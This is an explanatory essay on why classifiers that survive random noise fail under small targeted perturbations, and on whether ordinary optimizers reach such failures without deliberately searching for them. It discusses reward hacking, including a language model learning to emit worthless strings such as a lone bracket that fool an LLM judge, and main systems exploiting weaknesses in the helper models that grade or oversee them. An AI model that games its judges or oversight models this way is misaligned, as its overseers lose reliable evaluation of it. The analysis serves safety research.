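# Random-Noise Robustness, Worst-Case Failure, and Whether Exploits Need Targeted Search

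## What the robustness gap is, and two conclusions drawn from it

Many systems withstand large random disturbances but fail under much smaller ones with the right shape. The best-studied cases are image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "aeroplane" to a picture. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested ResNet50, a widely used classifier, on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into a thousand classes. For each photograph that the network labelled correctly, they computed the direction of pixel change that increases the network's error fastest, then tried 256 step lengths in that direction to find the shortest one that changed the label. They found such a step for 94.2% of the photographs. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these photographs, up to ten times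 as large as the step that had worked. Only 2.5% of the photographs changed label under any of these random changes. For VGG19, a slightly older network, the two figures were 97.07% and 1.4%.

The robustness gap is the difference between these two kinds of tolerance. It also occurs outside software. In a pipe, for example, a well-shaped push can start turbulence with far less energy than a random one needs.

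People have drawn opposite conclusions from such results. Some argue that if only a deliberate search finds the bad conditions, they pose little risk to a system that nobody is attacking. Others argue that anything that searches hard enough for a good score will end up in the bad conditions wherever they score well, even without an attacker. Most of the dispute concerns AI systems, which have many such weaknesses and do a great deal of searching, but it also applies to software that designs bridges or circuits.

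### The terms

Random-noise robustness means how well a system keeps working when disturbances come at random from a stated distribution. Worst-case robustness means the size of the smallest disturbance, of any shape, that makes the system fail. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, give both a geometric form. Think of a picture as a point x in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and of the classifier as a way of cutting that space into regions, one per label. The worst-case robustness at x is the length of the shortest vector r for which x + r gets a different label. In other words, it is the distance from x to the nearest boundary. For the random version, pick a direction v uniformly at random and move along the line x + tv, forwards or backwards, until the label changes. The smallest |t| that does it is the robustness in that direction. Both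 quantities are distances to a boundary of the same region, so one can compare them directly. (Authors often report their ratio, which for a nearly flat boundary comes to roughly the square root of the number of dimensions.)

Sutton and colleagues instead fix the size of the disturbance and ask about its effect. They call a classifier ε-stable at x if no disturbance of size up to ε changes the label. It is ε-stable *with confidence υ*, with respect to a distribution μ, if a random disturbance drawn from μ leaves the label unchanged with probability at least υ. A classifier can meet the second condition with υ at 0.9999 and still fail the first. Whether it meets the second can depend heavily on the choice of μ, which is easy to overlook.

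The exploit regime is the set of inputs, states, designs or actions in which a system fails, or in which the model used to judge the system fails. For one of the photographs above, it consists of every change that flips the label. Its measure is the probability assigned to it by a reference distribution, such as Gaussian noise or the outputs of an untrained policy (the rule or network that picks a system's actions). A regime is rare if its measure is small, so whether it is rare depends on the distribution. For example, label-flipping changes are very rare among random changes to a photograph but typical among changes that follow the gradient of the error.

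*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives a recent example from language models. It studies a model that learns to solve mathematics problems from the verdicts of a second language model, the judge. Some judges accept worthless answers, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before this training, 19 of the first model's 174,760 answers, or about one in 9,200, fell into any of 14 families of such answers. Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on examples that included the worthless strings, and it began to produce them far more often. The judges and the set of worthless answers had not changed, so the rarity of these answers had depended on the model.

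A targeted search aims to find failures. For example, someone might drive around town looking for streets where a digital road map gives the wrong speed limit. A general-purpose optimizer searches for high scores on an ordinary goal and has no instruction to cause failure. A navigation app that uses the same map to find the quickest route is one example. Suppose the map lists one narrow lane as a motorway. The app isn't designed to look for map errors, but it will often choose the lane for trips in that part of town because routes through it look quick. If the map had instead listed a motorway as a lane, the app would have steered traffic away from the error because routes along that road would have looked slow.

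The app's computed travel time is a proxy objective, a measurable score that an optimizer pursues in place of what people want (here, to arrive early). Reward hacking occurs when an optimizer improves its proxy score in ways its designers did not intend and would not accept.

### Why safety arguments depend on it

Testers can check a system's safety by disturbing it at random many times and counting the failures. Sutton and colleagues argue that this is a poor way to find the kind of weaknesses that classifiers have. They prove that, for a point near a flat boundary, the chance that one random disturbance carries it across shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, even when the disturbance is much larger than the distance to the boundary. Zero failures in 2,000 trials, or even two million, is therefore good evidence that the system withstands random noise, but hardly any evidence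 about how near the closest failure is. That may be enough if the system will only ever meet noise, but not if some part of the system optimizes, because an optimizer's choices do not follow the distribution that the testers used.

Arguments that rest on a simplified model of a machine run into the same difficulty. An engineer can treat a circuit as a set of on-off switches because its designers keep it within the range where that description holds. An optimizer that chooses the machine's inputs or lays out its parts stays within that range only if its goal or options keep it there.

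In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI examined what this means for plans to make AI safe. Most such plans rely on a helper model, a network that grades, checks or corrects the main system. If training rewards the main system for whatever the helper approves, it also pushes the main system to exploit any weaknesses in the helper. FAR.AI rated several plans, by its own account subjectively, on the main system's ability to exploit the helper and separately on its incentive to do so. Reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, where the helper is a network that scores the main system's behaviour, got "medium" for ability and "high" for incentive. Imitation learning, where the main system copies demonstrations, also got "medium" for ability but "low" for incentive, and a lower overall risk. The adversary doesn't have to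 be cunning. FAR.AI notes that it might in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error).

### The argument from rarity

The reassuring conclusion seldom appears written out in full. Its premises are roughly these:

1. Under random noise, failures are rare.
2. Things that rare turn up only when somebody looks for them.
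3. An optimizer with an ordinary goal does not look for failures.
4. So an optimizer with an ordinary goal will not reach them, and the system is safe as long as nobody attacks it.

The first premise is often a measurement, as with ResNet50, and the exponential bound gives the second some support, because an event whose probability shrinks exponentially with a hundred thousand dimensions is very unlikely to happen by chance. The third premise resembles a serious argument in the debate about AI safety. In the discussion of the online essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019), the researcher Rohin Shah responded to the suggestion that builders of a vastly superhuman AI must put security against adversaries first. He said that people can decline to build powerful adversarial optimizers, preferably by making systems that try to do what their users want, which never become adversaries. Shah thought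 builders would still need very low failure rates, because a "random" failure might itself produce an adversarial optimizer, which would make the failure hard to correct. But low failure rates without an adversary are much easier to achieve than security against one.

The link between premises 2 and 3 is weak because "looking for" something can mean having it as an objective or searching by a feature it happens to have. The navigation app doesn't have map errors as its objective, but it does search for fast roads, and the error is a road that the map lists as fast. If "looking for" has only the first meaning, premise 3 is true by definition, but premise 2 must then claim that only a search aimed at failure will work. That is a factual claim, which could be right for some systems and wrong for others. The argument also changes subject, from what noise does in the first line to what an optimizer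 does in the last.

### The argument from selection

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. A search for high scores ends where scores are high.
2. Some failures score high.
3. So a sufficiently capable optimizer reaches failures, although nothing in its goal mentions them.

Scott Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) gives probably the clearest statement of the idea behind it. A single draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 exceeds 4 about 0.003% of the time. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which is the figure for both tails.) The largest of 100,000 draws exceeds 4 about 96% of the time, and the largest of a million practically always does. Simply picking the largest draw produces these results, without a search for numbers above 4 in particular. Garrabrant stresses in a closing note that the point covers "any optimization at all", adversarial or not.

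A second example from the same essay concerns small mistakes in the goal. Suppose a rule draws numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With only ten draws, selection is weak. The number kept will be near 0 or near 1, about equally often, and changing 0.499 to 0.501 hardly affects the outcome. With ten thousand draws, selection is strong enough for that 0.002 difference to decide the result, so the first rule almost always keeps a number near 1 and the second a number near 0.

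Both examples use plain numbers, and applying them to real failures requires an explanation of how a failure comes to score well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives one in *Goodhart's Curse*, starting from what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Suppose someone must choose among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value are typically off by $2. The other five would each lose $20, and their estimates are typically off by $100. Every estimate is unbiased, meaning it is too high as often as too low. Yet whoever picks the action with the highest estimate will pick one of the bad five about nine times in ten, because the largest overestimates occur among them. Adding options makes this problem worse. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to a capable AI that "neutrally" optimizes a proxy for human values. Such an AI would tend to choose options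 where the proxy most overstates the real value, and a more powerful AI would find smaller errors because it could reach more of the possible options.

A commenter on *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who draws a parallel with computer security, where failures that "would never arise by accident can be sought out and exploited". Soares adds that odd edge cases tend to be extreme, and that objective functions often reach their maximum at extremes.

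How widely this argument applies depends on premise 2, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has yet convincingly worked out the exact conditions under which the curse applies. For instance, if the proxy and the true value are jointly normal with a positive correlation, choosing the option with the highest proxy is the best available strategy and will probably yield a very high true value, though somewhat lower than the proxy suggested. The phrase "sufficiently capable" is also a weakness. If an optimizer misses an exploit, a defender of the argument can always say that it was not capable enough, so without an independent measure of capability the argument yields no predictions.

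The two arguments conflict only over failures that are rare under noise and also score well. Both sides can agree that an ordinary optimizer avoids failures that score badly, and failures that are common under noise turn up without an optimizer.

### Four questions

For failures of that sort, the outcome depends on four things that are easy to run together.

How rare the exploit regime is depends on the distribution. A figure for Gaussian noise does not apply to the outputs of a trained network, which can be much more or much less likely to fall in the regime.

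The effort needed to find a failure depends on the search method and the attacker's access. With blind sampling, it depends on how rare the failure is, since the expected number of tries is one divided by the failure's measure. Sutton and colleagues used a different method that needed one gradient and at most 256 trial steps for each photograph. FAR.AI distinguishes between an attacker with only a general idea of how the helper works, one who can send it queries, and one who holds its weights and source code.

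Lyu and colleagues write that reinforcement learning can strengthen a pattern "only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it". A pattern may be too rare to be sampled, or the judge may not reward it. The second condition matters because only some errors make a choice look better than it is. For example, a map that lists a lane as a motorway will attract traffic to the lane, while listing a motorway as a lane is also an error but won't attract traffic.

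Optimization pressure usually means how far selection moves outcomes away from the reference distribution. Where possible, researchers measure it as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, in units called nats. If there are no ties, keeping the best of n independent draws gives a divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 3.6 for the best of 100 and 10.5 for the best of 100,000. When a weak optimizer doesn't use an exploit, we can't tell from that alone whether the exploit is unrewarded or the search was too short.

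## Image classifiers: the geometry of the gap and its measured size

Geometry explains much of the gap between random-noise and worst-case robustness in image classifiers. A ResNet50 input image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 dimensions. In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly parallel to any given boundary between labels. A random change can therefore be very large without bringing the image much closer to a different label.

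### The flat boundary

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance r. The shortest step to a different label goes straight at the boundary and has length r. A step of length t in a random direction brings the image closer to the boundary by t × c, where c is the component of the direction's unit vector that points straight at the boundary. The step reaches the boundary when t = r/c.

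By Pythagoras, the squares of the direction's d components add up to 1. No component is special, so each square averages 1/d. That makes c typically about 1/√d and the required step about √d × r. √d is 388 for photographs at ResNet50's size and 55 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures with 3,072 values each.

The distance to the wall varies a lot around this figure, depending on the direction. It is more than about 1.5 × √d × r along half of all random lines, and less than about 0.5 × √d × r along one in twenty.

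Fawzi and colleagues also worked out the cases between a random direction and the worst one. In these cases, a searcher receives m random directions and looks for the shortest combination of them that changes the label. The best choice is the projection of the direction toward the boundary onto the m-dimensional subspace. This projection keeps about √(m/d) of the original length, so the searcher needs a step of about √(d/m) × r. This gives the worst case when m equals d and the random case when m equals 1. With 1% of the dimensions, the step is only 10 times r. Ten random directions out of 150,528 reduce it from 388 times r to about 123 times r. Control over a small part of the input is therefore enough to change the label with a much smaller step than a random direction needs, if the searcher uses that part well.

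### Curved boundaries

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Fawzi and colleagues asked how much a boundary can curve before the law stops holding. To measure the curvature of the boundary between two labels, they take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary at a given point without crossing it, and keep the smaller of the two. R is the smallest such radius along the whole boundary, and the curvature κ is 1/R. A flat boundary has an infinite R and zero curvature.

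The √(d/m) law then holds up to modest constant factors, with high probability, if

κ × r ≤ (0.2/ζ) × (m/d),

where ζ is a constant that is close to 1 for large m. In terms of the ball, R must be at least about 5 × (d/m) times the distance to the boundary. For a search over 1% of the dimensions, that means roughly 500 times the distance. For a single random direction in a ResNet50-sized photograph, it means at least 750,000 times. The condition covers boundaries between pairs of labels and can fail at the corners where three labels meet. It is also sufficient rather than necessary, so a network that violates it might still follow the law.

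κ is hard to compute in so many dimensions, so the team tested the law's prediction directly on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images and a fresh random subspace for each. When the search covered 1% of the dimensions, the shortest successful step for VGG-19 on ImageNet was on average 1.04 times the predicted length. The largest discrepancy was 1.10 times the predicted length, for a small network on CIFAR-10. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries also looked nearly straight except near the corners. The tests went no lower than 1% of the dimensions, however, so they support the √(d/m) law much better than its extreme case, a factor of √d for one random direction.

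The subspace doesn't have to be random. One demonstration allowed only mixtures of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", printed at various sizes and positions. These mixtures formed a subspace with about 1/228 as many dimensions as the picture. A mixture too faint to see changed the network's label to "pineapple".

### From an error rate to a distance

The same geometry can also be used in reverse, to estimate how close the nearest error is given the share of noisy pictures that a network gets wrong. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) does this for Gaussian noise, which adds an independent normal draw with standard deviation σ to every value in the picture.

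Along the one direction that points at a flat wall, such noise moves the picture by a normal draw with standard deviation σ, however many other dimensions there are. The picture crosses the wall when this draw exceeds the distance r. So the error rate μ equals Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z. Solving for the distance gives

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If a classifier gets 1% of noisy pictures wrong at σ = 0.1, its nearest error lies at distance 0.23, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and 2.33 × 0.1 is 0.23. In three dimensions, a typical draw of this noise has length 0.17, which is about the same as the distance to the nearest error. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a typical draw has length 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. The classifier is right on 99% of pictures with this much noise, even though the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical draw.

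This agrees with the √d law. When the noise is √d times as long as the worst-case step, σ equals r, and the formula gives an error rate of 16%. The formula also implies that errors can be close even when the error rate is low. If only one noisy picture in a billion were misclassified at σ = 0.1, there would still be an error at distance 0.60, about a ninth of the length of the noise.

To test whether real networks behave this way, Ford and colleagues found, for each test picture, the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest misclassified picture with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps that increase the network's error while staying within a set distance of the original. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, the distance they found was close to the formula's prediction. The largest departures came from a network trained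 on pictures altered by this kind of attack (adversarial training), whose errors were further away than predicted.

An estimate based on one kind of error can miss another kind that is much closer, as one panda photograph shows. At σ = 0.08, with noise of typical length 31, the classifier labeled one noisy copy in a thousand "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and a search aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

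#### The isoperimetric inequality

The formula assumes a flat wall, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to regions of any shape. Among all regions that Gaussian noise hits with a given probability, a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat wall, has the fewest noisy points near it. If the same probability is spread over bubbles, threads or any other shape, more of the noisy points are near the region.

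So for any network, if a share μ of noisy copies fail and μ is below one half, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of a failure. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so the original picture could in principle be unusually far from any failure.

For five networks, Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test picture and searched for the nearest error to each copy. The distances were close to the theorem's upper limit, so for networks that fail this often in noise, the errors could hardly be much further from the noisy pictures. The failure rate in noise is enough to explain why the errors are so near, without any strange defect in the boundary.

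Keeping failures distant therefore requires a very low error rate. For the distance to exceed 5 at σ = 0.6, the rate must be below 10⁻¹⁵, which is far too low to confirm by drawing samples.

### Counting failures in small pictures

Sutton and colleagues measured the gap on ImageNet and on three collections of small pictures: CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and a German collection of traffic signs. For the small pictures, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and used the same attack as for ResNet50. For each picture on which the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random changes at several multiples of the size of the successful step. The table gives medians for test pictures over pairs of neighbouring classes. The last three columns are shares of only those pictures on which the attack succeeded.

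| Collection | Values per picture | Fell to the gradient attack | Failed in 2,000 draws at 2× | at 5× | at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |

The table counts a picture as failed if any of its 2,000 draws changed its label, so the failure rate per draw is much lower than the rate per picture. At ten times the attack's length, 4 of the 2,000 draws changed the label of one aeroplane picture, and 83 changed the label of one cat picture. The values behind the medians also vary widely. Of the nine CIFAR-10 pairs behind the 41% figure, five are between 40% and 46% and the other four are between 6% and 17%.

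#### Why the flat-wall prediction is so far off

At first sight, 41% is a serious problem for the flat-wall account. For a wall at distance r and a random change drawn from a ball k times as large, the exponential bound that Sutton and colleagues proved limits the chance of crossing to

½ (1 − 1/k²)^(n/2),

where n is the number of dimensions. For k = 10 and n = 3,072, that is about one in ten million. The exact chance is lower still, about one in 70 million. Over 2,000 draws, about 3 pictures in 100,000 should fail. The experiment found over 10,000 times as many.

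However, the prediction uses the attack's step length as the distance to the boundary, and that length is only an upper bound. The attack moved in a straight line along a gradient computed at the original picture, and another direction may well have reached the boundary in a shorter distance. The predicted failure rate is very sensitive to that distance. With a flat boundary, almost no pictures would fail if the distance equaled the attack's step. If it were 62% of the step for every picture, the failure rate would match the observed 41%, and if it were half the step, more than 99% of pictures would fail.

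We can also use the failure counts in the table to estimate how far the pictures are from the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a CIFAR-10 picture has an even chance of failing at least once in 2,000 draws when its true distance is about 12% of the attack's step (at 2×), 31% (at 5×) or 61% (at 10×). The CIFAR-10 row is therefore roughly what we would expect if the boundary lay within 61% of the attack's step for two pictures in five, within 31% for one in forty, and within 12% for one in six hundred. That seems plausible for such a simple attack. The cat also fits this pattern. The attack needed a step of 1.94, while the half-space formula gives a distance of 0.61, based on the cat's 83 failures under random changes of length 19.4. Curved boundaries could produce similar counts, so we can't determine from the counts alone whether the boundaries are curved or are flat and closer than the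 attack's step.

Either way, such counts are a poor measure of the gap's size but good evidence of its direction. If the attack overestimated the distance to the boundary, the true worst-case step is shorter than the one it found, and the gap is wider than the table indicates.

### Does training on noise help?

If a lower error rate on noisy images means the decision boundary is farther away, training a network on noisy images should make it harder to attack. Researchers have reported quite different results.

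Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit. Training on Gaussian noise increased the distance to the nearest errors, and adversarial training made networks better at handling noise. Each method helped most with the problem it targeted. Sutton and colleagues concluded that noise training does little against attacks and greatly reduces accuracy. In one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, they randomly shifted each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by up to 0.5 during training. Across nine pairs of classes, the attack still succeeded on 74% to 99% of test pictures, compared with 78% to 99% without noise training. Accuracy at telling ships from trucks dropped from 95.8% to 85.4%.

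Part of this disagreement comes from what the teams counted. Sutton and colleagues counted a picture as susceptible if any step up to length 5 fooled the network, but the average successful attack on the ordinary networks had a length between about 0.4 and 1.4. A network could therefore double the distance between its pictures and the boundary without improving on that measure. The average length of a successful attack rose for five of the nine pairs and fell for four. It rose from 0.37 to 0.71 for birds and cats, and fell from 1.41 to 0.77 for horses and ships. The rises may overstate the benefit, because the less accurate networks misclassified some of the pictures nearest the boundary, and these dropped out of the average.

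The amount of training data probably explains more. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained a network to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself, an artificial task with a practically unlimited supply of correctly labelled pictures. They used 66 million training pictures, each only once. When trained without noise, the network classified 98.75% of test pictures correctly, but only 12.86% after an attack of length 0.15. Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08 raised accuracy under attack to 92.84%.

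The half-space formula explains this. The network must misclassify fewer than about 3% of the noisy copies of a picture at σ = 0.08 for the nearest error to lie beyond 0.15. That is achievable with 66 million clean examples. On the much smaller CIFAR-10, a network that Ford and colleagues trained at σ = 0.15 was right on 99.9% of noisy training pictures but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures, so it had mostly learned its own training set. Noise training therefore seems to help to the extent that a network learns to label new noisy pictures, which takes a great deal of data.

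Defending a network by training it on noise also gets harder as pictures grow. Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of their drawings and doubled the attack's length to 0.30 to keep the change per pixel the same. The noise-trained network's accuracy under attack was then 88.52%. The researchers don't expect the method to scale indefinitely. Even on the smaller drawings, the attack did much more damage to the noise-trained network than random noise of the same length.

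The two kinds of robustness also don't always improve together. Ford and colleagues examined a network adversarially trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that are almost entirely black and white. The network appears to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. Rounding cancels any small change, which made the network harder to attack, but it also made the network easier to confuse with large random changes. Under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

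### When random tests do find the failures

A classifier can be highly accurate even when its boundary is close to nearly every picture. Sutton and colleagues show this with a simple model in which the pictures of each class fill a ball of radius 1, the two centres are 0.1 apart, and the boundary is a flat wall halfway between them. In two or three dimensions, the balls would overlap almost completely and the wall would be a terrible classifier, but in 10,000 dimensions it misclassifies fewer than 2 points in a million. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies very close to any flat cut through its centre, so nearly all points of each class are about 0.05 from the wall, on the correct side. A step of about 0.05 straight towards the wall is enough to change a typical point's label, while a random change of length 1 moves only about 2 points in 10,000 across.

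Random noise does find failures if there is no margin between the classes. Suppose the wall cuts a single ball in half and each half has its own label. The classifier is perfect, but typical points lie less than 0.01 from the wall. A random change of length 1 also moves a point by about 0.01 towards or away from the wall, so about a quarter of such changes cross it. Adding dimensions doesn't make these failures rare, because the distance to the wall and the movement towards it shrink together. The team proved that the failure rate in this model stays above a fixed positive number however large the dimension becomes.

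Sutton and colleagues describe this as a case in which the discrepancy between random and adversarial changes disappears. That is right for detection, since a handful of random trials would expose the weakness. But the worst-case step is still roughly a hundred times shorter than the random change that finds the failure. Random changes of a fixed size now reach the decision boundary because the small margin that kept them from it is gone.

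Changing the reference distribution can also expose failures. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 networks that performed better under another kind of disturbance did much worse than an ordinary network when contrast was reduced. On the harshest contrast test, the ordinary network classified 85.7% of images correctly, compared with 55.3% for an adversarially trained network and 19.4% for one trained on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1.

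An ImageNet network trained on noise correctly classified 57% of pictures with the heaviest Gaussian noise when the noise was added directly. It classified only 10% correctly on the published version of the same test, whose makers had saved the noisy pictures as compressed JPEG files. The compression is hard for a person to see, and nobody designed it to fool the network. So a small change can cause failures without any search for them, if the change has structure that Gaussian noise lacks. This doesn't show that ordinary processing usually has this effect, but it counts against the idea that only an attack can reach such failures.

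### Bounds on the distance, and the cost of finding a failure

The experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet date from 2016 to 2024 and used networks that are now old, but researchers still treat the gap as a basic fact. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, October 2026), a tutorial on networks with guaranteed robustness, states that worst-case changes take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

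Some current work measures only the response to noise. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to a network's inputs many times and reports a level that the network's error stays below in 95% of the trials. The method is simple and needs no access to the network's internals, so it suits questions about noisy instruments. It can't locate the nearest failure, because very little of a random perturbation points towards it. The paper's largest inputs are MNIST digits with 784 values, and at that size a typical noise vector is already 28 times as long as its component towards any one decision boundary.

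An attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because it may miss a closer failure. A lower bound requires a proof. Brau and colleagues describe networks that provide one by limiting how fast their scores can change. Suppose that changing the input by a distance d moves the vector of scores by at most Ld, where L is the Lipschitz constant. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by a margin M, then no change shorter than M/(L√2) can alter the predicted label. One ordinary run of the network gives M and hence the guarantee.

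In most ordinary network designs, scores also change at a limited rate, but the easily computed limit is usually so loose that the guaranteed distance is close to zero. Exact verification of common networks is NP-complete, so it is impractical for large ones. The standard attention layer in transformers, the design behind today's language models, has no finite limit of this kind. The tutorial reports that nobody has certified a transformer at distances comparable to those for older image networks. For the largest systems, then, people mostly have upper bounds from attacks.

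Random noise can also help guarantee robustness. Sutton and colleagues argue that methods relying on random noise to detect or certify need exponentially many samples, but their argument applies to the search for a nearby failure of a given network. Randomized smoothing, which Brau and colleagues compare with their own approach, instead builds a new classifier that labels many noisy copies of a picture and returns the majority vote. A small change to the original picture changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't overturn a clear majority. The size of the majority determines how far the picture can move before the vote might change. This guarantee holds with a stated probability and covers only the vote, so the underlying network may still fail on a picture very close to the original. Smoothing also requires many runs of the network for every label.

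#### One step of the gradient

A recent proof helps explain why failures are easy to find even though guarantees are hard to obtain. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study untrained convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet50, with random weights. The networks sort inputs into two classes by whether the output is positive or negative. With probability at least 95%, a single step along the gradient changes the answer, and the length of that step does not grow with the number of values in the input. An input with d values of ordinary size has length about √d, so the step is roughly 1/√d of the input's length. Up to a constant factor, that is the smallest change that could be expected to work.

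A slightly simplified version of the proof, in which the input follows the gradient continuously, rests on three facts that hold with high probability:

- The output at the starting point is no larger than some constant a.
- The gradient there has length at least C, another constant.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore keeps a length of at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers a positive output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output becomes negative. The network is nearly linear over this short distance, so computing the gradient once is enough to find a direction that changes the output's sign.

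The theorem applies only to networks with a fixed number of layers that don't widen too much and with smooth activation functions. This excludes the popular ReLU, though the paper conjectures that the result holds there too. The theorem also covers random networks, and trained ones could differ. But the proof shows that this weakness can arise without flawed training data or an unlucky training run. Trained networks behave much the same way in practice, since the single-gradient attacks described above succeeded on most pictures.

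If the decision boundary were flat, finding one failure in CIFAR-10's dimensions would take about 70 million random changes, each ten times as long as the shortest change that causes a failure. A gradient search needs at most a few hundred runs of the network. Failures are rare under random noise, but that rarity is almost no guide to how hard they are to find by following the gradient.

The searches in these experiments all followed the slope of the network's error, so they were targeted. An optimizer with an ordinary goal would follow a different slope. The flat wall gives a rough idea of how much that matters. If the worst-case step to the wall is r, a path whose direction has a component c towards the wall reaches it after a distance of r/c. For a random direction in a ResNet50-sized photograph, c is about 1/388. If an ordinary goal gave a direction with c equal to 0.1, the path would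 reach the wall after 10 times the worst-case step, about 1/39 of the distance noise would need.

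## Theory of search: when a rare region is easy or hard to reach

A region's rarity determines how much work it takes to reach only when the search samples blindly, and the argument from rarity is appealing mostly because of that case. Other kinds of search can reach extremely improbable regions in a few hundred steps, while some regions appear to be unreachable by any practical search, even one that targets them.

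### Blind sampling

A blind search draws outcomes from the reference distribution and learns nothing from its misses. If a region has probability p, the chance that at least one of n draws lands in it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a random draw has a one-in-a-million chance of landing in a region, a thousand draws have about a 0.1% chance of hitting it at least once, and a million draws have a 63% chance. A 99% chance takes 4.6 million draws.

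Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring of n draws, so it can end in the region only if at least one draw lands there. If each draw lands there with probability p, best-of-n ends there with probability at most np, however the draws are scored.

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference distribution, ln n − (n − 1)/n, follows from ranks. Let u be the share of the reference distribution that an outcome beats. For a single draw, u is uniform on [0, 1]. For the best of n draws, u has density nuⁿ⁻¹, which is higher near 1. The divergence is the average of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n − 1) ln u under that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

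The formula is exact only if the same outcome never turns up twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is otherwise an upper bound, although much of the literature treats it as an equality. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. More generally, if the best outcome has probability p, the divergence levels off at ln(1/p), which is also the smallest divergence at which any process can land in a region of probability p every time. When p is one in a million, this divergence is 13.8 nats.

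### What a limited divergence allows

An optimizer with fewer nats can still land in the region some of the time. Let a be the probability of the region after optimization. Suppose we forget everything about an outcome except whether it falls in the region. Throwing away detail can't increase a KL divergence. This fact is called the data processing inequality, and Mroueh (2024) uses it in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* to bound the divergence of best-of-n. Here it gives

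KL ≥ a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

The right-hand side equals a ln(1/p) + (1 − a) ln(1/(1 − p)) − h(a), where h(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. The middle term is never negative, so we can drop it, and h(a) is at most ln 2. Rearranging gives

P(region) ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

With 1 nat and a region of probability one in a million, the bound is 12%. Solving the original inequality numerically gives 9.5%. The bound falls slowly as the region gets rarer, because it depends on the logarithm of the region's probability. Making the region another million times rarer only lowers the bound to 6%.

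The bound is a worst case, and an actual optimizer can fall far short of it. Keeping the best of six draws also gives a divergence of just under 1 nat, but it reaches the region at most six times in a million. For a process to reach the region 9.5% of the time with the same divergence, nearly all of that divergence has to come from raising the region's probability, so the process needs some way to locate the region. Two optimizers with the same KL divergence may therefore have done very different amounts of search.

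### Quantilizers

The best formal support for the argument from rarity is the quantilizer, a deliberately limited optimizer designed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, illustrates the problem by describing an agent that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as the things a person might do in the same position. It ranks the actions by the proxy objective, keeps the top share q of the probability, and picks at random from what is left. Each action that survives becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others drop to zero. So for any cost that is never negative,

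expected cost ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the reference distribution.

This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Suppose q = 0.01 and one action in a million causes $10 million of damage. Under the reference distribution, the expected damage is $10 per decision. Even if every harmful action scores highest, the quantilizer's chance of causing the damage is at most one in 10,000, and its expected damage is at most $1,000 per decision.

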